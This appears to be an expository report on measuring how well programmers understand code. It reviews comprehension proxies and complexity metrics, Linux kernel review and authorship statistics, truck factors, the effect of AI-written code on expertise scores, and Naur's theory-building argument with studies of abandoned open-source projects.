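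The researchers averaged each proxy over the students, used it to rank the methods, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which for rankings without ties is:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

The time students took to predict the output had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' ranking, meaning that it put 26 of the 28 pairs in the experts' order and reversed the other two. The table shows nine of the 14 proxies.

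| Task | Measure | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Time | 0.86 |
| Predict the output | Time, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Summarise the method | Time | 0.71 |
| Rate the task's difficulty | Rating | 0.64 |
| Rate the method's difficulty | Rating | 0.50 |
| Read the method before the questions | Time | 0.50 |
| Rate the task's difficulty | Time | 0.18 |
| Answer a question about syntax | Time | −0.21 |
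| Answer a question about syntax | Correctness | −0.37 |

The grades for the summaries were less reliable than the time students took to write them. Arvan and colleagues call the ratings weak in their introduction and moderate in their results. "Moderate" seems fairer, because the task difficulty rating did only about one pair worse than the time spent on summaries.

Arvan and colleagues recommend timing students as they answer questions about a program's output, and they advise caution about earlier studies that relied only on questions about syntax. In one of these studies, Asenov and colleagues tested whether a richer display of code helps comprehension by asking yes-or-no questions about the code's structure. Participants may have become faster at spotting structural features without understanding the program any better.

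Eight methods are too few to separate the best proxies. Reversing one pair of methods changes the correlation by 0.07, which is the difference between the top two proxies. The experts' ranking is also uncertain in places. For one pair, two engineers chose one order, two chose the other, and the fifth called it a tie.

The proxies kept much the same order when the researchers combined the experts' rankings differently or used each expert's ranking separately. But these checks used the same eight methods, so they can't show whether the result would hold for other methods. Each method also had only one output question, and some questions may have taken longer because they needed more arithmetic. The study is good evidence for choosing output questions over syntax questions, but it doesn't establish that time is better than every alternative.

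The time programmers take to answer questions about code measures how hard the code is to understand, which is different from how well a particular person has understood it. Students who considered themselves better programmers than their classmates gave more correct answers about output and purpose, but they weren't reliably faster. Someone who guesses immediately can also be fast without understanding the code. Time may therefore be good for comparing the difficulty of two methods but poor for comparing how well two people understand the same method.

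### When learning more does not help with a change

Researchers often assume that people who understand a program better will also change it better. Shaft and Vessey (2006), in *The Role of Cognitive Fit in the Relationship Between Software Comprehension and Modification*, tested this assumption with 24 professionals who worked on accounting software in COBOL. Each participant worked on two programs of just over 400 lines. One produced a payroll, a familiar subject, and the other analysed water quality, an unfamiliar one.

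Participants studied each program for 15 minutes and answered 20 yes-or-no questions from memory. They then had 35 minutes to make a change, and answered 20 more questions afterward. Half of the participants had to produce new output using information from an additional file, which required knowing the program's goals. The other half had to add another level of grouping to a report, which depended more on knowing the order in which statements ran.

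Shaft and Vessey expected people who knew a program's subject to think mainly about its purpose, and people who didn't to think mainly about its control flow. A change has cognitive fit if it requires the kind of knowledge the programmer is already concentrating on. In this experiment, the change that used a new file fitted the payroll program, and the change to the report's grouping fitted the water program.

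When there was a fit, participants whose scores improved more between the two sets of questions also made more progress on the change (correlations of 0.49 and 0.52). When there was no fit, those who improved more made less progress (−0.30 and −0.35). Neither the score before the change nor the score after it predicted how well participants did on it.

Shaft and Vessey's explanation is that reading and changing the program compete for attention when they require different knowledge. For example, someone who keeps learning about what the payroll is for may have less time to work out where the new grouping belongs.

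Each of the four correlations comes from only 12 people and could easily be due to chance. The difference between the conditions with and without a fit is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.007). However, the researchers did not control how much people learned while making the change, so some may have read more because they were stuck. The performance score mainly measured how much of the change participants finished, and it averaged 46 out of 100. With so little time, reading that did not help with the change took time they needed to finish it. This may be less of a problem in ordinary work.

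The questions covered goals, data flow, control flow and the conditions for actions in equal numbers, but a change may depend on only a few facts about the program. A participant could answer most of the questions correctly and still not know one of those facts. A general comprehension score may therefore be a poor way to predict whether someone can make a particular change safely.

### Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity

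Testing people takes time, so it would be useful to estimate from the code alone how hard it is to understand. A complexity metric is a number that a tool calculates from source code for this kind of purpose. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976 to identify code that is hard to test or maintain:

```
cyclomatic complexity = decision points + 1
```

A decision point is a place where the program can go more than one way, such as an "if" or a loop. A switch, which compares a value with a list of cases and runs the code for the one that matches, has a decision point for each case. This switch has ten cases and a default for all other values:

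```
switch digit
    case 0: name = "zero"
    case 1: name = "one"
    ... (cases 2 to 8 follow the same pattern)
    case 9: name = "nine"
    default: name = "not a digit"
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is 10 + 1 = 11. The next piece of code adds up the sales of several shops over several days, using three nested loops:

```
for each shop
    for each day
        for each sale
            total = total + sale
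```

A function whose only branches are three nested loops has a cyclomatic complexity of just 3 + 1 = 4, although a reader has to keep track of all three loops at once. A longer but repetitive switch statement can be easier to follow, because someone who has read two of its cases can guess the rest.

The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to deal with such examples. Its main rule gives each control structure one point, plus one for every structure that encloses it. A whole switch counts as one structure:

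```
switch:       1
nested loops: 1 + 2 + 3 = 6
```

The metric adds points for other features, including functions that call themselves and sequences of logical operators such as "and" and "or". By default, SonarSource's tool warns developers about functions that score above 15.

The nested loops score as harder than the switch on cognitive complexity, but as easier on cyclomatic complexity. Cognitive complexity, the newer metric, seems to give the more sensible ranking for these two examples, but that doesn't show that it works for code in general.

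### Whether the metrics predict difficulty

The most discouraging test is in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019), which collected 444 evaluations of Java methods from 63 people, most of them students. Participants read up to eight methods each and said whether they had understood them. For each method they said they understood, they answered three questions to check their understanding. The researchers also recorded how long participants took.

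One study tested 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, readability measures, documentation quality and the developer's experience. None captured how well people understood the code or how well they thought they understood it. Combining metrics improved the predictions, but not enough to make them useful in practice.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. They combined data from ten earlier experiments, including one by Scalabrino and colleagues, which together covered 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. The table shows how strongly cognitive complexity correlated with each type of proxy.

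| Proxy | Experiments | Expected sign | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | + | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how understandable the code is | 4 | − | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness | 6 | − | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain deactivation | 1 | − | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Cognitive complexity predicts time fairly well and correctness hardly at all. One likely reason is that people keep working on difficult code until they are confident of the answer, so the difficulty affects their time but not their accuracy. The figure for brain activity comes from a single study of 12 pieces of code, so it is weak evidence either way.

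The two papers disagree partly because they analysed the data differently. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each piece of code over everyone who had read it, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Scalabrino and colleagues tried to predict individual evaluations, which also depend on who is reading. When Arvan and colleagues analysed students one at a time, the correlations similarly became lower and more variable. A metric may thus predict how long a group will take on average but be little help to a manager in predicting how one developer will cope.

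In *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) measured understanding by the time people took to fix faults. Three Master's students worked on 32 methods from two open-source programs. They had no time limit and could run tests to check their repairs, so all of them eventually succeeded. Models that predicted the repair time from one or two code metrics were off by about 30% on average. Cognitive complexity did not predict it much better than older metrics did.

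This result is compatible with a correlation of 0.54, which leaves about 70% of the variation in time unexplained. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also didn't calculate the older metrics for all their data, so their average can't show that cognitive complexity is better than the older metrics. Still, Lavazza and colleagues' sample of three students is very small, and the students' individual habits could have strongly affected the models.

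The choice of task can change the result even when the people are the same. Kasto and Whalley compared code metrics with students' answers in a first-year Java exam. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that, in that study, cyclomatic complexity and several other metrics correlated with how well students worked out a program's output, but none correlated significantly with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. This makes sense because each extra branch or loop adds to what the reader must trace, but a familiar name or plan can reveal the purpose of a program even if it has many branches.

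*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021) reports an fMRI study of 19 people reading short pieces of code. Complexity metrics explained their responses only to a limited degree. Longer code demanded more attention, and code with a larger vocabulary put more strain on working memory. A single score that combines such features may therefore not show why a reader is having difficulty.

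*On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, another neuroscience-based study, found that both cyclomatic complexity and SonarSource's metric differed considerably from how complex programmers perceived code to be. Often, the metrics didn't rise steadily with perceived complexity, which makes it hard to justify a fixed threshold for deciding which functions are too complex. Muñoz Barón and colleagues couldn't recommend a threshold either, because only two of their ten experiments included any code that scored above 15.

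Developers can reasonably use these metrics to choose functions for a closer look, but a low score does not prove that people will understand the code. Neither metric would change if someone replaced every name in a program with a single letter, although meaningful names help readers find faults faster.

### Why no validated test covers a whole system

To validate a test of how well people understand a large system, researchers would need an independent way to tell who understands it. Arvan and colleagues could ask five engineers to read the same eight methods, but nobody could ask them to read a system of ten million lines. The people who know a large system best know different parts of it. If two of them disagreed about an answer, one might be wrong, or they might have different parts in mind.

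It is unclear what a test of understanding should cover. Asking programmers to predict an output works for a function with a few inputs, but a web browser has no single output that a person could work out. Questions about randomly chosen functions would favour people who know the details, while questions about the main components would favour architects. Developers also deliberately treat some parts of a system as black boxes, so a programmer who answers wrongly about a database's internals may have sensibly chosen not to study them.

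Preparing the answers would also take a great deal of work. The agreed architecture of Chromium did, and it covered only how the parts fit together. Questions about the reasons for a design may have no answer that anyone can check.

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate from a system's code how understandable the whole system is, but Scalabrino and colleagues point out that some of these have never been evaluated empirically. Capiluppi and colleagues based their measure on file sizes and how files are distributed among folders. They applied it to the histories of 19 open-source projects and found that understandability typically increased over time. Bansiya and Davis, using a different model on two applications, found that it decreased as developers added features. Both trends could be real, since the systems were different, but there is no way to tell without testing people.

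A test of understanding should predict something useful, such as whether a developer will introduce faults. None of the 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed examined how understanding code affects anything else. This gap also affects experiments on whether AI assistants weaken understanding, because those experiments need a proxy for what people have learned.

One practical test would be to ask developers to predict the effects of a proposed change, then have them make the change to see if they were right. For a change to splitWords, a full answer would have to mention both the word count and the spelling checker. Researchers could check the answers by running the program, without agreeing on a complete description of it. But the test would cover only the changes the researchers had thought of, and good results on 20 changes might be weak evidence of how well a developer would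 predict the effects of another.

Such a test would also take up many busy developers' time. Researchers who study large projects therefore often use authorship, which they can count from the change history, as a stand-in for knowledge.

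## Who understands the Linux kernel

Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel in 1991 and still has the final say on every change. "Nobody knows the whole kernel anymore," he said at a conference in August 2018, according to eWeek's *Torvalds Says Open Source Is the Way to Combat Software Complexity* (2018). He added that after years of looking at patches (proposed changes to the code), he knew the big picture in every area and could tell whether a patch was right or wrong.

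Torvalds's statement is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is one person's opinion. He is well placed to judge the limits of his own knowledge. He can't be sure what everyone else knows, but he would probably have noticed if somebody knew the whole kernel. eWeek took him to mean that he doesn't know every line, which is a much weaker admission than not knowing how the system works. Questioning kernel developers about randomly chosen parts of the code would provide stronger direct evidence.

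All the other evidence is indirect. Researchers measure how much code there is and identify who wrote and reviewed it, then infer what those people know.

### The size of the kernel

The first version of the Linux kernel had about 10,000 lines, few enough for one person to know well. Release 7.2 has more than 43 million, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Nearly 6.4 million of them belong to the driver for AMD's graphics processors. A driver is code that operates a particular kind of device, so someone can know a lot about how the kernel works without having read the AMD driver.

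The total of 43 million covers every kind of file and includes comments and blank lines. Without comments and blank lines, release 6.19 had 19.2 million lines of C, the kernel's main language, according to *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026). This figure also leaves out header files, which contain definitions that other files share. Reading these lines once would still take years of full-time work.

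The code would change a great deal in the meantime. A record 2,362 developers contributed to release 7.0 in April 2026, 489 of them for the first time, as Corbet (2026) reports in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*. Release 7.3 broke that record in October, with 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, including 807 newcomers, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. (A commit is a change, or a group of changes, that a project records as one step.)

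Given these figures, it is practically impossible for anyone to know every current line. Someone could still know what each part does and how the parts fit together, which is roughly what Torvalds claims for himself.

### How a patch reaches Torvalds

The kernel consists of subsystems, such as memory management and networking, and each has one or more maintainers, who review and accept changes to it. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy with Torvalds at the top and a group of trusted lieutenants below him. *On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains what maintainers do.

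A developer who has fixed a bug in a Bluetooth driver can look up where to send the patch in a file called MAINTAINERS, which lists who looks after each part of the kernel. The developer emails the patch to the maintainer and a public mailing list, where other developers may read it and object.

The maintainer reads the patch, tests it if possible and adds it to the subsystem's own copy of the code. Every weekday, the project combines these copies into a trial version called linux-next. This often reveals problems, and each maintainer fixes the ones that affect their part of the kernel. Subsystem maintainers then review the patches they have collected one last time and send them to Torvalds.

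People higher in the hierarchy see more patches and have less time for each. Jakub Kicinski signed off 991 patches written by other developers during the 70 days it took to develop release 6.19, or about 14 a day (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Release 7.0 contained 14,251 commits and took nine weeks. If Torvalds had spent two minutes on each commit, he would have needed seven and a half hours a day, including weekends. He must therefore accept most patches mainly because he trusts the maintainers who sent them.

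Torvalds's claim that he can recognise a wrong patch is also untested. Many wrong patches are accepted. Przymus and colleagues analysed 6,464 vulnerabilities that the kernel project has catalogued since February 2024, although the project catalogues almost any fix for a weakness, however minor. Torvalds may never have looked closely at the patches that caused them, but their number is a reason not to treat acceptance into the kernel as proof that someone understood everything a patch would do.

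### How much maintainers can review

Zhou and colleagues measured maintainers' workloads by the number of files they looked after, the number of commits to those files and how many people wrote them. More than three quarters of the files had several maintainers, so the researchers divided each file's activity equally among them. On this measure, the average driver maintainer was responsible for 25 files and about five commits a month. The median was three files and less than half a commit a month.

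The averages are so much higher because a few people do most of the work. About 10% of driver maintainers handled 80% of the work on drivers, while the same share in memory management took 80% of the maintainers. The average load did not grow between 2009 and 2016 because the number of maintainers rose faster than the number of commits. However, this average is a poor measure of the load on the few people who handle most of the driver work.

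One way to relieve them is to appoint more maintainers for the same files. Zhou and colleagues compared files with different numbers of maintainers, allowing for differences between people and between parts of the kernel. If n is the number of maintainers, the relationship was roughly this:

```
output per maintainer ∝ 1 / √n
total output          ∝ n × 1 / √n = √n
```

Doubling the output takes four times as many maintainers. For example, four maintainers together handle twice as much as one would, so each handles half as much.

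This estimate is a weak guide to what would happen if the project appointed more maintainers. It measures output by the activity in the files, not by the work each person did, so someone who is a maintainer in name only makes the others look less productive. Busy files may also attract more maintainers, rather than more maintainers causing more activity.

More recent figures suggest that reviewers can't keep up. In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the memory management mailing list, which grew from about 17,000 e-mails in 2015 to 50,000 in 2025. They sampled 228 discussions from 2024, containing 1,633 patches. Of these patches, 53.2% received no review, and maintainers responded to only 23.2%. In another sample, covering ten years, 73.87% of patches received no review.

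Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted. Developers often send patches in series, and the 1,633 patches averaged about seven per discussion. If a reviewer reads a whole series but replies to only one message, the other patches look unreviewed. The project may also have rejected or ignored many of the patches. Of those that went into release 6.19, Corbet found that 56% carried a tag naming a reviewer. The other 44% have no recorded reader besides the author and the maintainers who passed the patch on.

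Lin and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in reviewing kernel patches is a shortage of experts, and suggest that many developers don't feel confident reviewing complex patches outside their own area. Administrative work isn't the main obstacle, since only 21.5% of the patches in their study required tasks reserved for maintainers, such as merging. In their sample of reviewers' replies from the past decade, design was the most common subject, at 40%, while automatic tools accounted for just 7.3% of the feedback. If this explanation is right, the queue of unreviewed patches is a sign that few people understand each part of the kernel well enough to judge a change to it.

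### Degree of authorship

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects*, studied who wrote the files in 66 releases of Linux. They used a score called degree of authorship (DOA), which they calculated from the change history for each developer and file:

```
DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)
```

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of later changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number other people made. Because of the logarithm, each additional change by someone else lowers the score by less than the one before. The weights come from an experiment with professional Java developers, not kernel programmers.

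In the paper's example, Bob creates a file. Alice then changes it eight times, Bob three times and Carol twice.

| Developer | Created the file | Own changes | Others' changes | DOA | Share of highest DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Yes | 3 | 10 | 4.11 | 1.00 |
| Alice | No | 8 | 5 | 4.03 | 0.98 |
| Carol | No | 2 | 11 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

A developer counts as an author if their DOA is at least 3.293 and more than 0.75 of the highest for that file. Bob and Alice are therefore authors and Carol is not. (The paper prints 4.30 for Bob, but the formula gives 4.11. The same two people qualify either way.)

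The score gives a file's creator a large and lasting advantage. Someone who creates a file and never touches it again remains an author until one other person has changed it ten times, or 30 other people have changed it once each. By then the creator may have forgotten most of what was in the file, and much of the original code may be gone.

By release 4.17 in 2018, the kernel had received contributions from 15,873 developers, and 26% of them were authors of at least one file. The share is low partly because some people contribute only briefly. Corbet looked at 5,424 developers who first contributed to a 5.x release and found that 36% never contributed to another.

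Most authors knew, at best, a tiny part of the kernel. Half had written three files or fewer, and 76% had written files in only one subsystem. The subsystems in this study were large, and drivers alone made up nearly half of all files. But when Avelino and colleagues divided the code into 16 parts instead, 74% of authors still worked in only one.

Authors in the core of the kernel, which includes the scheduler and memory management, were an exception. Only 17% worked nowhere else. This makes sense because a change to the core can affect code almost anywhere. In the 1990s, when the kernel was a small fraction of its present size, Bowman and colleagues had found that nearly every subsystem depended on nearly every other.

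Authorship also became less concentrated as the kernel grew. The ten most prolific authors accounted for 43% of the files in 2005 and 14% in 2018. This is some of the better indirect evidence that nobody knows the whole kernel, since even ten people together had written only a small part of it. But the evidence is only good if authorship is a reasonable guide to knowledge. To check this, Avelino and colleagues asked 159 developers from ten projects to say who maintained certain files. In the open-source projects, the authorship score had a hit rate of 62%, and simpler methods, such as counting each person's commits, performed about as well.

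### The truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave it in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues estimate it from degree of authorship in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). Their algorithm repeatedly removes the remaining developer who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

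Suppose a project has ten files. Ann is an author of files 1 to 5, Ben of files 4 to 7, Cara of files 8 and 9, and Dev of file 10. If Ann leaves, files 1 to 3 have no author, but the other 70% still do. Ben now has the most files, and if he leaves too, only files 8 to 10, or 30%, still have an author. The truck factor is therefore 2.

In a study of 133 popular projects, 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2. Linux had the highest, at 57, followed by a project with 23. This suggests that knowledge of the kernel is unusually widely spread. The Linux figure leaves out drivers, on the grounds that the kernel can work without most of them.

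Such exclusions can greatly change the result. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation recipes and 2 when they excluded them. Many people wrote the recipes, but few of them need to know how Homebrew itself works.

The researchers tested their estimates by asking the projects' developers two questions. In 84% of the clear answers, developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified their project's main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Many of the rest said that someone else could take over, and two projects had survived such a loss. A third project had lost its only main author and was almost inactive.

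Authorship seems to be a better guide to who built a project than to who is indispensable now. Several developers objected that the algorithm named people who had stopped contributing long ago. One said that if code is old enough, even its original author has to approach it as if it were new.

The truck factor of 57 means that if the 57 most prolific authors left, more than half of the files outside the drivers would have no author left in the project. It doesn't mean that those 57 people between them understand the kernel. The algorithm treats all files as equally important and ignores how they work together, so it could not detect the loss of the only person who knew why two subsystems interact as they do.

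Individual files usually depend on far fewer people than whole projects do. Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, examined 7.49 billion files in public projects. For 90.58% of them, only one developer had ever touched the file. For 95.07%, one developer had made at least half of the file's commits, which Mockus defines as a truck factor of 1.

These percentages apply only loosely to Linux, because 84% of the projects had just one developer. But Avelino and colleagues found that even in the kernel, 73% of files had only one author in 2018. The two figures measure different things, because people who made only small changes to a kernel file don't count as its authors.

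Such counts can easily go wrong because many developers commit under several names and e-mail addresses, so one person can look like several. When Mockus merged these duplicates, the share of files that seemed to have several developers fell from 14.94% to 9.42%. Avelino and colleagues merged the more obvious duplicates in the Linux history, but any they missed would make knowledge of the kernel look more widely spread than it was.

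### Ownership and faults in Windows

If authorship reflects knowledge, code should have more faults when many of the people changing it have done little work on it before. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues tested this on Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they measured the share of commits made by its most active developer and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the commits.

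Components with more minor contributors had more failures before and after release, even when the researchers controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change. Components in which one developer had made a large share of the commits tended to have fewer failures, though this relationship was weaker.

One would expect this if minor contributors often don't understand the code they change. But the study only observed which components had problems. People from other teams may come to fix a component that is already failing, and they would count as minor contributors. The results are good evidence that commit counts are useful for estimating risk, but weaker evidence that a lack of knowledge caused the failures.

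### Knowledge that authorship misses

The author of a piece of code may not understand it. The programmer who copied the NCHNGE line had only guessed what it was for, yet he would have been the author of the new function. People can also understand code they didn't write. Zhou and colleagues point out that some kernel maintainers write no code at all.

Avelino and colleagues calculated degree of authorship only from who wrote each commit, even though the history also records who added it to the repository. These maintainers therefore get no credit for adding other people's patches, and the score misses some of the people who have seen the most new code. Kicinski signed off 991 patches by other people for release 6.19 but was not among the 20 developers with the most commits of their own. Charles Keepax, who reviewed 310 commits for the same release, mostly for sound drivers, wasn't among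 those 20 either.

Torvalds is the extreme case of a developer whose knowledge of the kernel would hardly show up in a study of authorship. Corbet says he rarely appears among the developers who changed the most lines in a release, and he did so in 7.0 because of one change to how the kernel requests memory. If his big picture of the kernel is accurate, he acquired much of it by reading patches.

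Although 76% of authors work in one subsystem, this doesn't prove that they understand only one, or that nobody understands them all. Someone might in principle have learned the whole kernel through review. The number of patches is a better argument against this than the authorship figures are. Even the most active reviewer named in the statistics for 6.19 reviewed only about 2% of that release's commits. Sign-offs cover more patches but are weaker evidence of close reading, and Kicinski's 991 were still only 7% of the release.

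Reviewing patches also teaches people much more about code that changes than about code that doesn't. Regardless of the scores, there may be parts of the kernel that nobody remembers because they haven't changed for years. Peter Naur argued in the 1980s that the team that built a program holds this kind of knowledge, and that it may be lost when the team breaks up.

### AI-written code

Authorship is an even poorer guide to knowledge when a developer commits AI-written code. The kernel project asks contributors to mark such commits with an Assisted-by tag. Only 31 of the 14,251 commits in release 7.0 had one, but Corbet writes that many contributors clearly leave it out. In September 2026, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version of release 7.3. Constantin (2026) notes in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that nobody had checked whether Torvalds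 was right.

Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated how AI might affect expertise scores. They collected 1,672 cases in which developers had used code from a ChatGPT conversation and linked to the conversation in their project. On average, the developers had copied 39% of the code. Cury and Avelino then took the histories of 24 popular projects, randomly picked between 10% and 50% of each developer's files, and subtracted 39% of the lines the developer had added to them.

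They couldn't use degree of authorship for this because it counts commits, not lines. They used a later score, degree of expertise, which depends on how many lines a developer added to a file, whether the developer created it, how long it is and how recently the developer changed it. Including recency addresses the complaint about authors who left long ago.

The truck factor changed in 87 of the 120 simulated cases (73%), and it fell in 86 of those. For Linux, it fell from 604 to 564 when AI had contributed to half of each developer's files. But 604 is more than ten times the earlier estimate of 57, although both come from essentially the same algorithm. The kernel had grown between the two estimates, but the gap is so large that neither number is a very reliable count of the people the project can't do without.

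The simulation assumes that developers learn nothing from code they copy and calculates what would follow, so it doesn't show that AI reduces anyone's knowledge. Some developers study the code before committing it, and others may have copied code from websites without understanding it long before ChatGPT.

The small effect isn't reassuring either, because it follows largely from the formula. Degree of expertise uses the logarithm of the number of lines added, so removing 39% of them lowers a typical score by only about 0.11, compared with an average score of 2.84. Removing 90% would lower it by about 0.5. A developer could leave nearly all the writing to an AI system and still be rated an expert on the file.

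Degree of authorship counts a commit the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. If a contributor submits an AI-written patch to the kernel without understanding it, the score will credit the contributor, even though the maintainer who reviewed the patch may be the only person who understands it.

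## Programming as theory building and the loss of understanding

A change history records who wrote a piece of code, but not who can explain it. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the ability to explain a program is the main product of programming, and that the code is secondary. If he was right, a project can keep all its code and still lose the main product of that work when the people who can explain it leave.

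### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur, a Danish computer scientist, took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it intelligently and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The activity can be as ordinary as planning where to put furniture.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each part of the code deals with, say why the code is the way it is, and respond to a new demand with a change that suits the existing design. The programmer who copied the NCHNGE line could say what the variable counted but not why.

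Naur claimed that documents can't contain a programmer's theory of a program. To design a good change, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur compared this to Newton's mechanics, where a person has to know that force equals mass times acceleration and also recognise that the law applies to pendulums and planets. He held that nobody can write down criteria for this kind of similarity, any more than for the similarity of faces or the taste of wines. Newcomers therefore have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student works with a teacher.

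In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. Computers may go on running it for years, and the death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considered it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documents alone. He advised companies to discard the code of a dead program and let the new team solve the original problem from scratch.

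### The compiler and the monitoring system

In Naur's first case, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different computer, and arranged for group A to provide the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

Group B designed the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. Several major proposals ignored facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B planned to add patches instead, which would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's design. Group A's members spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

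With this help, group B produced the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it useless.

The second case concerns a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, starting when it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who operated particular installations had documentation and guidance from the producer, but regularly had problems because they misunderstood the documentation. The programmers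 who diagnosed faults solved these problems easily.

### Which steps are observations

Both cases report observed events, although Naur heard about some of them from other people and gives no names or counts. They show that good documentation didn't stop experienced people from proposing poor designs, but not that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. Group B overlooked facilities that the documents described, and the operators misunderstood documents they had. In both cases, the people who did better had also spent far more time with the program. A simpler explanation is that people need a lot of practice before they can apply what they have read.

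The claim that a theory cannot be written down therefore rests on the argument about similarity. Even if nobody can list criteria for when two demands are alike, a reader may still learn to recognise the likeness from written examples. Students learn to apply Newton's laws partly by working through textbook problems. Letovsky and Soloway also thought that better documentation would have prevented the NCHNGE mistake. Naur could reply that whoever writes the documents can't foresee which facts a future change will require. This practical limit is a good reason to expect gaps in any documentation, but it doesn't prove that some knowledge is inexpressible.

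Naur's claim that a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves is partly a definition, so no evidence could show that a program had outlived its team. If newcomers later explained the code and changed it well, Naur could say they had built a different theory.

Naur also made a weaker claim, that reviving a program is costly and may produce a new theory that conflicts with parts of the code. This would be false if, for example, teams that had never met the original developers changed programs as quickly and as well as teams that had. The compiler's later history is relevant evidence, but it is a single case with no comparison. The compiler might also have decayed over ten years if group A had looked after it.

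### Projects that outsiders took over

Open-source projects offer a larger test, because their histories show when the main developers stopped contributing and whether anyone replaced them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined popular projects on GitHub. The study used the truck-factor algorithm to identify each project's main developers, and counted a project as abandoned when all of them had left. An abandoned project counted as surviving if it later gained at least one new main developer. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on a much wider range of projects.

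| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Survived the loss | 41% of those | 27% of those |

The gap between 16% and 90% is partly due to the choice of projects. The first study took the most popular ones in six programming languages, while the second required only 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and ten contributors. The studies also seem to have defined leaving differently. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone if the project had continued for at least a year after their last commit, so a project in which everyone stopped at once would not count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone inactive for a year as gone, which could include the author of a small program that was finished.

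In both studies, a single new main developer was usually enough, accounting for 86% of the survivals in the first and 96% in the second. Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned projects. These developers named lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the project's code as the main barriers, so understanding the code was apparently not their biggest problem. But the survey could only reach people who had succeeded, so it would have missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

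These survivals count against the strongest reading of Naur, that a program can't be rescued once its original team is gone, but they are compatible with most of what he wrote. He thought a new team would rarely start with no knowledge of the old theory, and the newcomers in the survey mostly contributed because they used the software themselves, so they already knew what it was for. We also can't tell from a commit history whether the newcomers had talked to the original developers, or whether their changes suited the design. The projects that didn't survive are equally weak evidence for his view, since a project can end because nobody wants it any more.

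### What leaves with a developer

A project can also lose knowledge gradually while its team survives. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues measured this in Chromium and in a system at the telecommunications company Avaya. They attributed each line of code to the last developer to change it. They called a file abandoned if at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left, and counted the files that became abandoned each quarter.

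The Avaya project lost 209 files in an average quarter, but Rigby and colleagues estimated an average of 797 for the worst 5% of quarters. For Chromium, the figures were 194 and 709. The estimates for the worst quarters are rough because they come from a curve fitted to only eight quarters of data from Avaya and 17 from Chromium, and 5% of either is less than one quarter.

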